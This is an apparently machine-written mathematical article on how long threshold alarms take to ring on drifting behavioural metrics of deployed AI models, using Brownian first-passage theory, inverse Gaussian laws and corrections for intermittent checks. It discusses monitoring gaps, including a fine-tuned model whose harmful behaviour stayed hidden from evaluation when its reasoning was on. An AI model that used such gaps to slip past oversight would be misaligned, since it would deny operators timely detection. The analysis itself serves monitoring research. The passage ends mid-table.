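# Expected detection delay of threshold alarms on drifting metrics: the Brownian first-passage model and the monitoring of deployed AI models

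## Threshold alarms and the argument that they can be arbitrarily late

A threshold alarm goes off when a monitored number first reaches a value fixed in advance. Organisations that run AI models can set such alarms on measurements of how the models behave, such as the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. The alarm, also known as a tripwire, is meant to bring in a human when a model's behaviour has moved too far from what the tests before release found.

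When a metric moves at random with no tendency to rise or fall, a threshold alarm on it is certain to ring eventually, but the average wait is infinite. This theorem from probability theory can be used to argue that a threshold alarm on an AI model may come arbitrarily late. The argument also depends on claims about AI models and about alarms, and those claims could be false.

### What operators measure

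A behavioural metric is a number that an operator computes repeatedly from a model's outputs. Many of these metrics concern refusals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which the model's reply did not facilitate the harm. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives a compliance rate. Over 16 policy areas and seven languages, Claude Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation), so its compliance rate was 5.33%. With the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai, the harmless response rate was 99.53% and the compliance rate was 0.47%. The same model's compliance rate differed by a factor of about eleven between the two set-ups, so a metric depends on the set-up as well as the model. It also depends on how strict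 the grading is. Anthropic grades conservatively, and some of the replies it marked as failures had refused the explicit request but then drifted into related practical detail.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate, so developers also count unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports both a "safe completion rate" (how often the model's replies and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies) and how often the model turns down legitimate requests. OpenAI continues to monitor the same categories after launch. It built the test set from difficult conversations, so the error rates on that set do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter errors. To estimate that for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a sample that resembles real traffic and estimated how often disallowed content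 appears in it.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists metrics besides refusals that an operator might follow over time: task performance, the rate of hallucinations (confident false statements), fairness, and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). For some metrics, a second AI model grades outputs on a scale, and the operator tracks the average grade instead of a rate.

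### How a reading comes about

An operator estimates a compliance rate by putting a set of questions to the model, having a judge (usually another AI model) sort each answer into a category, and counting the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built three such sets. For harmful requests, he took 35 questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and counted a refusal as the aligned answer. For two other traits, whether a model declines resources beyond what its task needs and whether it accepts being stopped or modified, he wrote 30 questions each in six different wordings. He counted hedged or conditional answers to these questions as not aligned, and a different scoring rule would give a different rate.

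Two runs on an unchanged model can give different results because the model's answers vary and the judge makes mistakes. Kaplan asks whether a rise in the misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% means that anything has changed. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the model under test, not the judge.

The *level* is the true value of the metric at a given time, roughly what unlimited questions and a perfect judge would yield. A *reading* is one measured value, equal to the level plus sampling and scoring error. The error can be large. If an operator asks a model 35 questions once each, one more compliant answer raises the reading by almost three percentage points.

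### What the alarm does

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held workshops on monitoring with people from government agencies, universities and industry. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that participants asked for performance baselines and then for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. The paper lists setting baselines and thresholds and detecting degradation among the unsolved difficulties. One participant found it unclear what anyone plans to do after detecting an anomaly.

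Xie gives the general form of a monitoring alarm as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\}.$$

Here $Z_t$ is the score of the $t$-th interaction, $W_t$ is a statistic the operator computes from all scores so far, $b$ is a limit the operator chooses to keep false alarms rare, and "inf" gives the earliest time at which the statistic exceeds the limit. An alarm might lead to recalibration, an audit, human review, or the suspension of a feature. The fixed-threshold alarm is about the simplest case, since $W_t$ is just the current reading of the metric and earlier readings that did not set off the alarm are ignored.

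No alarm can detect a failure that leaves its metric unchanged. Kaplan produced an example when he fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which a varying share was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training data were harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Bajaj (2026) calls the general condition "evaluation blindness", in a paper of the same name, and notes that the mean time to detection is then infinite for as long as the operator keeps the same set of measurements. The argument from Brownian motion concerns a different case, in which the metric does move and the alarm is sure to ring.

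### A compliance rate that starts at 5%

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests at release, close to the figure for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, and the operator sets the alarm at 8%. The distance $a$ from the starting level to the threshold is then 3 percentage points. Suppose also that a fair coin toss decides each day whether the level rises or falls by 0.3 points. This movement is a *random walk*.

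The level cannot reach 8% before day 10, and it does so on day 10 only if the first ten tosses all come up heads, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. It might first reach 8% on day 40, or it might be at 3.2% on day 60, with 4.8 points left to climb instead of the original 3. Even then, it would have no tendency to return to 5%.

The standard deviation of the possible levels grows with the square root of time. It is 0.3 points after one day, 1.5 points after 25 days and 3 points after 100 days, when it equals the distance to the threshold. The *volatility* $\sigma$ measures the size of this random movement, here 0.3 points per square root of a day.

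If the operator flips the imaginary coin four times a day instead of once and halves the step to 0.15 points, the spread at the end of each day stays the same. Repeating this refinement indefinitely gives *Brownian motion*, a continuous random process whose changes over separate time intervals are independent and normally distributed, with variance $\sigma^2 t$ over an interval of length $t$. Its formulas are simpler than those of the random walk, and because its path has no jumps, it cannot cross the threshold without hitting 8% exactly.

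If the coin is loaded, the path has a *drift* $\mu$, the average rate at which the level moves. A drift of 0.01 points a day raises the average level by 3 points in 300 days. With a fair coin, $\mu$ is zero, so the average over many runs stays at 5%, although the level still moves within each run.

The moment at which the path first touches the threshold is the *first-passage time* $T$, or hitting time. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026), a paper about particles that travel to a receiver, has the standard definition,

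$$T = \inf\{t > 0 : X_t = \lambda\},$$

where $X_t$ is the particle's position and $\lambda$ its distance from the receiver at the start. For the alarm, $X_t$ is the number of points by which the level has risen and $\lambda$ is $a$. A doctoral thesis, *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025), models the threshold as an absorbing wall that ends a path on contact, and studies the "survival probability", the chance that a path has stayed below the wall up to a given time. For an alarm this is the chance that it has not rung yet. The same question comes up in machine maintenance, where *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) has the example of an engineer who wants to know when vibration will first exceed a safety limit.

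### "Drift" in machine learning

People who work on AI models use the word "drift" much more loosely. Kaplan's "disposition drift" is any change in a model's tendencies. Bajaj's "model drift" covers shifts in a model's outputs that don't come from an update the deploying team can see, including shifts caused by updates that a provider makes without telling anyone. Xie applies the word to changes in the model, prompts, retrieval system, tools and refusal policy.

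A metric can drift in one sense and not in the other. If a provider's update lifts compliance from 5% to 7% overnight and it stays there, the metric has drifted in Bajaj's sense, but no average rate of movement describes the jump well. A level whose daily changes are decided by a fair coin drifts in Kaplan's sense, because it changes every day, but its $\mu$ is zero. From here on, *drift* means only $\mu$, and *behaviour change* means any change in how a deployed model behaves.

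### The argument

With these terms the case against fixed-threshold alarms takes four lines.

1. The level of a behavioural metric on a deployed model moves like Brownian motion.
2. The alarm rings when the level first touches the threshold.
3. Without drift, the mean first-passage time of Brownian motion is infinite.
4. So the expected delay of such an alarm has no upper bound.

Only premise 3 is pure mathematics. Its proof uses a symmetry of the paths and holds for any volatility and any positive distance $a$, so an alarm at 5.1% has an infinite mean wait just as an alarm at 8% does. A wait that always ends can still have an infinite average. Suppose the wait is 1 day with probability 1/2, 2 days with probability 1/4, 4 days with probability 1/8, and so on. Every possible wait is finite, but each contributes half a day to the average, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average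 is infinite.

An infinite mean wait is also a much stronger property than the possibility of a very long wait. An alarm with a 1% chance of ringing each day can take arbitrarily long to ring, but its mean wait is 100 days.

Premise 1, that the level moves like Brownian motion, combines several empirical claims. The movements must be independent of one another, the volatility must stay constant, and there must be no jumps. Nothing may pull the level back towards a usual value or limit how far it can fall. This last condition fails for a compliance rate, which cannot fall below zero. Premise 1 also leaves the drift unspecified, whereas premise 3 requires it to be exactly zero. In Xie's simplest model of a monitored system, the scores instead follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, with no wandering in between. Determining which model better fits deployed AI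 models requires measurement.

Nobody can quite build the alarm in premise 2, because it requires the operator to see the level itself at every instant. Kumar, Zodage and Santhanam (2021), in *First detection of threshold crossing events under intermittent sensing*, point out that first-passage theory conventionally assumes a sensor that is always on. An operator who tests a model every Monday will miss a level that passes 8% on Tuesday and is back at 7.5% by the weekend. Sampling error can also set the alarm off while the level is still at 7%. The premise is further idealised in that it lets the alarm wait forever. *Foundation Model Forecasts* defines the crossing time only up to a fixed horizon and treats a longer wait as "censored", meaning known only to exceed the horizon. This is closer to the position of an operator who will replace the model within a year or two.

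Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need one more step. Premise 3 is about the first-passage time, which is measured from the start of monitoring, while the conclusion is about delay, which is measured from the event that the alarm ought to report. The argument contains no definition of that event. If the operator chose 8% because that is where compliance becomes unacceptable, an alarm that rings at first touch has zero delay, whether the level took ten days or ten years to get there. The infinite mean counts as lateness only if something had already gone wrong while the level was still below the threshold, and that depends on what counts as a behaviour change.

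## The waiting time when the metric has no drift

The infinite mean in premise 3 follows from a formula for the distribution of the first-passage time $T$. The formula gives the chance that an alarm has gone off by any given day, which is more useful to an operator than the mean alone. Rangarajan and Ding (2003), in *First Passage Distributions for Long Memory Processes*, trace the driftless formula to Louis Bachelier, who studied it around 1900 as a problem in finance. Erwin Schrödinger and Marian Smoluchowski added drift in 1915.

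The running example keeps its starting level of 5% and threshold of 8%, so $a$ is still 3 points, but the volatility $\sigma$ is now 0.5 points per square root of a day instead of 0.3. For now, the operator observes the level continuously, and the level has no lower limit.

### The reflection argument

Suppose 1,000 models all start at 5% and move independently of one another. How many of their alarms have rung by day 36?

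On day 36 the standard deviation of the level is $0.5 \times \sqrt{36} = 3$ points. The threshold is therefore one standard deviation above the start, and a normal distribution has 15.9% of its mass beyond that point. So about 159 models are above 8% on day 36, and all of their alarms have already rung, because a path without jumps must cross the threshold to get above it.

Alarms have also rung for some models that touched 8% earlier and have since fallen back below it. We can count these by reflecting the part of each path after its first touch across the 8% line, so that a later level of 7.4% becomes 8.6%. Without drift, the reflected path is exactly as probable as the original. Reflection pairs each path that touched the threshold and ended below it with one that touched it and ended above it, so the two groups are equally large. About 159 more alarms have therefore rung, for a total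 of about 317.

The general calculation is the same. Let $X_t$ be the number of points by which the level has risen by time $t$, and $\Phi(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Then

$$P(T \le t) = P(T \le t,\ X_t > a) + P(T \le t,\ X_t < a) = 2P(X_t > a) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)\right].$$

The case $X_t = a$ has probability zero, so it makes no difference.

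The flip assumes that the path starts afresh at the moment of first touch, which needs justification because $T$ is a random time that depends on the path. Brownian motion starts afresh at any time fixed in advance, because its increments are independent. Gilbert Hunt and Eugene Dynkin proved in the 1950s that it also does so at random times that an observer can recognise when they arrive, such as a first touch. The property fails at the moment when the level reaches its highest point of the year, since nobody can recognise that moment before the year is over, and the path can only stay lower after it. If we flipped the path at that moment, the result would no longer be Brownian motion.

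### The Lévy distribution and its quantiles

Differentiating the formula with respect to $t$ gives the probability density of the wait,

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

This is the Lévy distribution, also called the Lévy–Smirnov distribution in physics. The exponential factor makes very early alarms rare, with a 0.3% chance of one in the first four days. For long waits the exponential is close to 1, so the density falls as $t^{-3/2}$. Padash, Capała and colleagues (2025) solved the underlying diffusion equation numerically in *First-passage statistics for Lévy flights with a drift* and obtained the same curve, including the $t^{-3/2}$ tail.

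In the formula for $P(T \le t)$, the distance, the volatility and the time appear only in the combination $a/(\sigma\sqrt{t})$. All waits therefore scale with the single quantity $(a/\sigma)^2$, which is 36 days here. The time by which a share $p$ of alarms have rung is

$$t_p = \frac{(a/\sigma)^2}{\left[\Phi^{-1}(1 - p/2)\right]^2}.$$

In the running example, the density of the waiting time peaks on day 12, and 10% of alarms have gone off by about day 13. The median wait is about 79 days. By day 355, 75% have gone off, so the chance of no alarm in the first year is about 25%. It takes about 6.2 years for 90% of alarms to go off and over 600 years for 99%.

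All these times scale with the square of the distance to the threshold. With an alarm at 6.5% instead of 8%, the median is about 20 days. With an alarm at 5.1%, it is about two hours, but roughly one alarm in 120 would still not have gone off after a year. Such rare, long waits make the mean infinite even when the alarm nearly always goes off quickly.

### Certain to ring, with an infinite mean

The chance that the alarm is still silent at time $t$ is

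$$P(T > t) = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right) - 1 \approx \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi t}}.$$

The approximation holds for large $t$ because the argument of $\Phi$ is then close to zero, where $\Phi$ is nearly a straight line of slope $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Majumdar, Mounaix and Schehr (2017), in *Survival Probability of Random Walks and Lévy Flights on a Semi-Infinite Line*, reach the same expression by solving a diffusion equation in which the starting distance is the variable, instead of using the reflection principle.

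Since $1/\sqrt{t}$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, the alarm is certain to ring eventually. Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time of a Brownian motion*, notes that the density integrates to 1 only if the drift is zero or points towards the threshold. If the metric drifts away from the threshold, the alarm may never ring.

The mean of any waiting time equals the area under its curve of silence:

$$E[T] = \int_0^\infty P(T > t)\,dt.$$

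With no drift, the curve showing the chance that the alarm has not yet rung falls slowly: at long times, the chance halves only when the elapsed time quadruples. The area under the curve up to time $t$ therefore grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so the mean waiting time, which is the total area, is infinite. If the alarm instead had a constant chance of ringing each day, the curve would fall exponentially and the mean would be finite.

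Nobody can observe an infinite mean, because every record of alarms has an end. Suppose an operator stops the clock at a horizon $t$ and enters $t$ as the wait for every alarm that is still silent. The average entry, for long horizons, is approximately

$$E[\min(T,t)] \approx \frac{2a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2t}{\pi}}.$$

This leading term is too high by a roughly constant amount, which approaches $(a/\sigma)^2$, or 36 days. The third column below lists the exact values for the running example. The last column lists the average an operator would get by counting only the alarms that rang.

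| Horizon | Still silent | Average wait, silent alarms entered at the horizon | Average wait among alarms that rang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 150 days | 80 days |
| 10 years | 7.9% | 543 days | 277 days |
| 100 years | 2.5% | 1,794 days | 902 days |

Because the mean wait is infinite, the average measured in practice depends on how long people kept records. An operator with one year of data who leaves out the alarms that have not yet gone off would report a mean wait of 80 days, which looks plausible even though the true mean is infinite.

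Collecting more alarms does not help either. After a path reaches 8%, its wait to climb another 3 points to 11% is independent of the first wait and has the same distribution. The sum of $n$ independent waits is therefore distributed like a single wait for a threshold $n$ times as far away, which is distributed like $n^2$ times the original wait. The average of the $n$ waits is then distributed like $n$ times a single wait. A single wait has a median of 79 days, but the average over 100 alarms has a median of about 22 years, because one or two very long waits make up most of the total.

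### Why distance is not speed times time

A tempting shortcut avoids all this. A car that averages 100 kilometres an hour needs three hours for 300 kilometres, and by analogy the mean distance the level travels should equal the drift times the mean wait:

$$E[X_T] = \mu\,E[T].$$

This is Wald's identity, which holds whenever $E[T]$ is finite. The metric is exactly at the threshold when the alarm rings, so the left side is $a$. With an upward drift, the identity gives a mean wait of $a/\mu$. With no drift, it becomes $a = 0 \times E[T]$, which no finite $E[T]$ satisfies because $a > 0$. So $E[T]$ must be infinite, which proves the divergence again without using the distribution of $T$.

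The process is always 3 points up when the alarm rings, even though it has no tendency to rise and the average of $X_t$ over all runs is zero at any fixed time. Such a process is a martingale, the model of a fair game. The *optional stopping theorem* extends the zero average from fixed times to random ones, but only under certain conditions. One such condition is that, until the path stops, $|X_t|$ never exceeds a single random bound with a finite mean. A gambler who plays a fair game until she is 3 points ahead does win every time, but she needs unlimited credit and unlimited patience, which the conditions exclude.

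After one year, 75% of the paths have stopped at 3 points above their start. The average over all paths is still zero, so the other 25% must be about 9.2 points below their start on average. After ten years only 7.9% have not stopped, but on average they are about 35 points below their start. The fraction that has not stopped shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t}$ while its mean depth grows as $\sqrt{t}$, so its contribution to the overall average approaches minus 3 points. Every path eventually stops, so the average over stopped values is 3 points up, even though the average over all paths at any fixed time is zero.

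A weaker condition, that $\sqrt{T}$ have a finite mean, is also sufficient, but the first-passage time narrowly fails to meet it. The mean of $T^\alpha$ is finite for every $\alpha$ below one half and infinite at one half.

Since a compliance rate cannot fall below zero, the infinite mean in this example comes from levels that the real metric can never reach.

### An alarm on both sides

If the trouble comes from paths that wander far below the start, a second threshold down there should cure it. Suppose the operator adds an alarm at 2%, so that the level now has a band of 3 points on either side. While the level stays inside the band it cannot move more than 3 points from its start, and the optional stopping theorem applies. So does a companion identity for the square of the distance, $E[X_T^2] = \sigma^2 E[T]$. The squared distance at the exit is always $a^2$, and therefore

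$$E[T_{\text{band}}] = \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2} = 36 \text{ days}.$$

The same identity does not apply to the one-sided alarm, because the identity requires a finite mean wait and that alarm's mean wait is infinite. Applying it anyway would wrongly give 36 days, since the one-sided alarm also always stops at a squared distance of $a^2$.

The band changes the whole distribution of the waiting time, including its mean. The chance that the level is still inside the band falls exponentially, roughly as $(4/\pi)\exp(-\pi^2\sigma^2 t/8a^2)$. After a year this chance is about five in a million, compared with a 25% chance that the level has not yet crossed the single threshold.

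This fix is easy, but it does not make the metric reach 8% any sooner. The mean wait for an alarm is finite because the band also triggers an alarm at 2%, where the model complies with fewer harmful requests than at release. By symmetry, half of the alarms occur there. Such an alarm may still be worth investigating, for example if the model has also started to refuse legitimate requests. But the metric is then 6 points below 8%, and the mean time to reach 8% is again infinite.

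A band with unequal distances to its two lines shows why the mean wait for a one-sided alarm is infinite. If the upper line is $a$ points above the start and the lower line is $b$ points below it, the mean wait is $ab/\sigma^2$ and the chance of leaving at the top is $b/(a+b)$. A lower alarm at 0.5% would give a mean wait of 54 days, with 60% of exits at the top. As the lower line moves down, the chance of a top exit approaches 1, while the mean wait grows in proportion to $b$, without limit. A one-sided alarm is the limiting case, with the lower line infinitely far away.

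### Checking at intervals

Crossings that come and go between two checks lengthen the wait, and there is a neat approximation for the effect. Checking at intervals of length $\Delta$ acts like watching continuously with the threshold moved further away by

$$0.583\,\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}.$$

The quantity $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$ is the standard deviation of the level's movement between two checks. The constant is the average overshoot in units of $\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$, where the overshoot is how far the level is past the threshold at the check that triggers the alarm. In the running example with daily checks, the average overshoot is 0.29 points, so the level is typically near 8.3% when the alarm rings.

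Siegmund (1983), in *Corrected Diffusion Approximations and Their Applications*, surveys this type of correction. He calls the uncorrected Brownian approximation "rather crude" unless the number of steps is large, and recommends keeping the Brownian formula but putting the shifted threshold into it. For normally distributed steps he gives the constant as an integral,

$$\rho_+ = -\frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,\log\!\left\{\frac{2\left(1-e^{-\lambda^2/2}\right)}{\lambda^2}\right\}d\lambda \approx 0.583.$$

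Siegmund first reached the approximation by a heuristic argument in 1979. In *Brownian Approximations to First Passage Probabilities*, Siegmund and Yuh (1982) proved the correction for driftless walks. Their proof covers paths that cross the threshold and end at least a fixed distance below it, measured on the scale of the whole walk. They could not extend it to paths that end arbitrarily close to the threshold.

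In *Connecting Discrete and Continuous Path-Dependent Options*, Broadie, Glasserman and Kou state the result for normal steps as a probability of crossing by a given date, which is the form an operator needs. They were studying barrier options, financial contracts that take effect or lapse when a price crosses a set level. Traders had formulas for continuous monitoring, but many contracts check the price only on set dates. Broadie and colleagues write the constant as $-\zeta(1/2)/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.5826$, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function. The same constant gives the average gap between the highest level on the dates checked and the true highest level, even though the overshoot and the gap have different distributions. An operator who keeps a daily record would thus underestimate the peak by about 0.29 points on average.

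Applied to the running example, the correction gives these waits:

| Checks | Threshold acts as if it were at | Median wait | Silent after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 8.00% | 79 days | 25% |
| Every day | 8.29% | 95 days | 27% |
| Every 7 days | 8.77% | 125 days | 31% |
| Every 30 days | 9.60% | 186 days | 37% |

The last row is rough because the approximation is meant for many small steps, and the level moves by about 2.7 points in a typical month, almost the whole distance to the threshold. Even so, infrequent checks clearly lengthen the wait, though the increase is modest compared with the spread of the waits. Going from continuous to daily checks adds 16 days to a median wait of 79 days, while the wait at the 90th percentile is years in either case.

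Shifting the threshold slightly increases the constant factor in the probability that no alarm has sounded by time $t$, but that probability still falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the mean waiting time stays infinite. Denisov, Tarasov and Wachtel (2026), in *Corrected Diffusion Approximation for Random Walks Conditioned to Stay Positive*, bound the error of the normal approximation for the position of a walk that has not yet crossed the threshold, for any starting distance. They require only that the steps be independent and identically distributed, with zero mean and finite variance.

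### Steps that are not normal

Changes in a metric may not be normally distributed. For example, a metric might barely move for weeks and then shift by a point in a day. This should matter little over long periods if the variance is finite, by the central limit theorem, but a much stronger result holds for walks checked at regular intervals.

Consider first an operator who sets the threshold exactly at the current level, so that the alarm rings at the first check that finds any rise at all. Suppose that the steps between checks are independent and share one distribution, which is symmetric about zero and continuous (no single step size has positive probability). Then the chance that the alarm is still silent after $n$ checks is

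$$q_n = \binom{2n}{n}2^{-2n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi n}},$$

whatever the distribution of the steps. This is the Sparre Andersen theorem, after Erik Sparre Andersen. The original papers are Andersen's *On the fluctuations of sums of random variables* (1953) and its sequel, Andersen's *On the fluctuations of sums of random variables II* (1954). *On the first positive position of a random walker* (2025) lists the first values as 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and 35/128.

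The first two values can be calculated without knowing the step distribution, because the calculation uses only the direction of each step and which step is larger. The alarm stays silent at the first check if the level falls, which has probability 1/2. It then stays silent at the second check if the level falls again (probability 1/2), or if it rises by less than it fell before (probability 1/4, because the two step sizes have the same distribution and either is equally likely to be the larger). The probability that the alarm stays silent at both checks is therefore $1/2 \times 3/4 = 3/8$.

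For any number of checks, Andersen's general theorem does the same work. Let $S_n$ be the sum of the first $n$ steps. Then

$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty q_n s^n = \exp\!\left(\sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{s^n}{n}\,P(S_n < 0)\right).$$

For any symmetric continuous step distribution, each probability on the right is 1/2. The sum in the exponent is then $-\tfrac12\log(1-s)$, so the right side is $1/\sqrt{1-s}$, whose power series has the coefficients above.

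A threshold 3 points away can only make the wait longer, because if two walks take the same steps, the one that starts lower cannot cross first. So for any threshold above the start, the chance of no alarm in $n$ checks is at least $q_n$, which is about 3% after 365 daily checks. Since the sum of $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$ over all $n$ diverges, the mean wait is infinite for every threshold at or above the start and every step distribution that meets the conditions.

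The steps do affect how far the chance of silence exceeds this lower limit. Majumdar and colleagues show that for a walk starting at a fixed distance from the threshold, the chance of silence still falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but with a factor that depends on the distance and the whole step distribution. If the variance is finite and the distance is many steps, this factor is nearly the Brownian one with a shifted threshold. For normal steps, their shift is given by the same integral as Siegmund's 0.583. Physicists call such a shift the Milne extrapolation length, a term from the theory of light scattering. For steps with a two-sided exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the shift is about 0.71 standard deviations of a step. Occasional large steps thus make the overshoot larger and the wait somewhat longer.

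The $1/\sqrt{n}$ tail holds even when the steps have infinite variance. *Persistence and First-Passage Properties in Non-equilibrium Systems* (2013) stresses that the formula for $q_n$ is the same for exponential, normal, uniform and power-law-tailed steps. A threshold alarm on a metric that makes rare, enormous jumps in either direction therefore still has an infinite mean wait, even though such a metric does not behave like Brownian motion on any time scale.

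The coin-tossing walk falls outside the theorem because its steps don't have a continuous distribution. It can return exactly to its starting level, which doesn't count as a rise, so for large $n$ the chance of no alarm is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. That chance still falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Symmetry is another matter. *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Levy Flights* (2009) points out that with asymmetric steps, the chance of staying above the starting level differs from the chance of staying below it. Andersen's general formula also shows what an upward tilt does to the mean. Setting $s = 1$ turns the left side into the mean number of checks before the alarm rings:

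$$E[T] = \exp\!\left(\sum_{n=1}^\infty \frac{P(S_n < 0)}{n}\right).$$

Without drift, every probability in the sum is 1/2, so the sum diverges, growing only logarithmically in $n$. If normally distributed steps have any positive mean, the probability that the level is below its start after $n$ steps eventually falls exponentially, so the sum converges and the mean wait is finite.

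## The waiting time when the metric has drift

If the level has any upward drift, the mean wait for the alarm is $a/\mu$, the distance to the threshold divided by the drift. In the running example, a drift of 0.05 points a day gives a mean of 60 days, and a drift of 0.01 gives 300 days. Volatility does not change the mean, but it strongly affects how far a single wait is likely to be from it.

### The mean and the variance

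Wald's identity gives this mean only if $E[T]$ is finite, which we have yet to prove. Huang (2021), in *STAT253/317 Winter 2021 Lecture 24*, handles such cases by stopping the clock at a fixed day $n$ if nothing has happened by then. The stopped time $\min(T,n)$ cannot exceed $n$, so the identity certainly holds for it:

$$E[X_{\min(T,n)}] = \mu\,E[\min(T,n)].$$

At time $\min(T,n)$ the level has risen by at most $a$, so the left side is at most $a$. Hence $E[\min(T,n)] \le a/\mu$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow gives $E[T] \le a/\mu$. Since this mean is finite, Wald's identity applies to $T$ itself, and because $X_T = a$, it gives $E[T] = a/\mu$. Without drift, the right side of the equation is zero for every $n$, so the argument gives no upper bound on the mean wait.

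A companion identity gives the variance. It concerns the gap between the path and its trend line:

$$E[(X_T - \mu T)^2] = \sigma^2 E[T].$$

At the first touch the gap is $a - \mu T$, which is $-\mu$ times the deviation of $T$ from its mean. The left side is therefore $\mu^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \frac{a\sigma^2}{\mu^3}.$$

With $\mu = 0.05$ the standard deviation is about 77 days, around a mean of 60. With $\mu = 0.01$ it is about 866 days, around a mean of 300. (Huang's notes print the companion identity as $E[X_T^2] = \sigma^2E[T] + \mu^2E[T^2]$. That is correct at a fixed time, but at the first touch with $\mu = 0.05$ it would make $E[T^2]$ negative.)

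Checking at intervals lengthens the mean wait slightly. Wald's identity still holds, but the level is past the threshold by about $0.583\,\sigma\sqrt{\Delta}$ when the alarm rings, as in the driftless case. At 0.05 points a day, the mean wait becomes about 66 days with daily checks and 75 with weekly ones.

### The inverse Gaussian law

The reflection argument breaks down here, because a reflected path would drift downwards after the first touch and would no longer be as probable as the original. Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, gets round this with a useful fact about Brownian motion: once we know where a path ends at time $t$, the drift has no further influence on the route it took. Drift only makes some end points likelier than others. It multiplies the probability of every path that ends at $x$ by the same factor, $\exp(\mu x/\sigma^2 - \mu^2t/2\sigma^2)$. A path that first touches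 the threshold at time $t$ ends at $a$, so we can take the driftless density and multiply it by this factor with $x = a$:

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2t}\right)\times e^{a\mu/\sigma^2}\,e^{-\mu^2t/2\sigma^2} = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2t}\right).$$

This is the inverse Gaussian distribution. The middle expression separates the effect of drift into two factors. With $\mu = 0.05$, the constant factor $e^{a\mu/\sigma^2}$ raises the density of early alarms by 82%, while the last factor, $e^{-t/200}$ with $t$ in days, cuts off the long tail. The two effects cancel at day 120, and later alarms are rarer than they would be without drift. Any exponential cut-off, however weak, makes the mean finite.

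For the chance of an alarm by a given day, Huang averages over the possible end points and obtains

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right) + e^{2a\mu/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-a-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt t}\right).$$

Marshall and Olkin (2007), in *The Inverse Gaussian Distribution*, write that after Schrödinger and Smoluchowski, Hugo Hadwiger arrived at the distribution in 1940 while studying population growth, Maurice Tweedie in 1941 in an early application to clinical trials, and Abraham Wald in 1947 in sequential analysis. Wald's tests keep taking observations until the accumulated evidence reaches a limit, so the number of observations is a first-passage time. Tweedie named the distribution "inverse Gaussian". Koziol explains in *Introduction* that the name refers to an inverse relationship between its cumulant generating function (whose derivatives at zero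 give the mean, the variance and higher cumulants) and that of the normal distribution.

Statisticians usually write the law with the mean $m = a/\mu$ and a second parameter $\lambda$. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (Salariseddigh and Deppe, 2026), which uses the law for molecules carried by a fluid to a receiver, gives $\lambda = a^2/\sigma^2$ and the variance as $m^3/\lambda$. So $\lambda$ is the same $(a/\sigma)^2$ that set the scale of all waits in the driftless case, and it is 36 days in the running example.

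With drift, the average of recorded waits also settles near the expected wait as more are recorded. Tweedie showed in *Statistical Properties of Inverse Gaussian Distributions. I* that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean is the sample mean. At a drift of 0.05 points a day, the average of 100 independent waits has a standard error of about 8 days. Without drift, the average of 100 waits had a median of 22 years.

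### How much drift is enough to matter

The standard deviation of the wait divided by its mean is $1/\sqrt{a\mu/\sigma^2}$. The dimensionless ratio $a\mu/\sigma^2$ determines the shape of the distribution. The ratio is 0.6 for a drift of 0.05 points a day and 0.12 for a drift of 0.01.

If the ratio is well above 1, the trend carries the level to the threshold before random movement has much effect, and nearly every wait is close to $a/\mu$. For example, if the drift is 0.05 but the volatility is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ratio is 15. The mean wait is still 60 days, the median is 58, and the standard deviation is about 15 days. An operator who knew the drift could predict the alarm to within a few weeks.

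If the ratio is well below 1, random movement decides most waits, and the distribution looks like the driftless one until a time of about $2\sigma^2/\mu^2$, when the exponential cut-off takes hold. That is 200 days for a drift of 0.05, but 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, for a drift of 0.01. With the volatility back at 0.5, the running example gives these figures:

| Drift (points a day) | $a\mu/\sigma^2$ | Mean wait | Median wait | Silent after 1 year | Silent after 10 years |
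|---|---|---|---|---|---|
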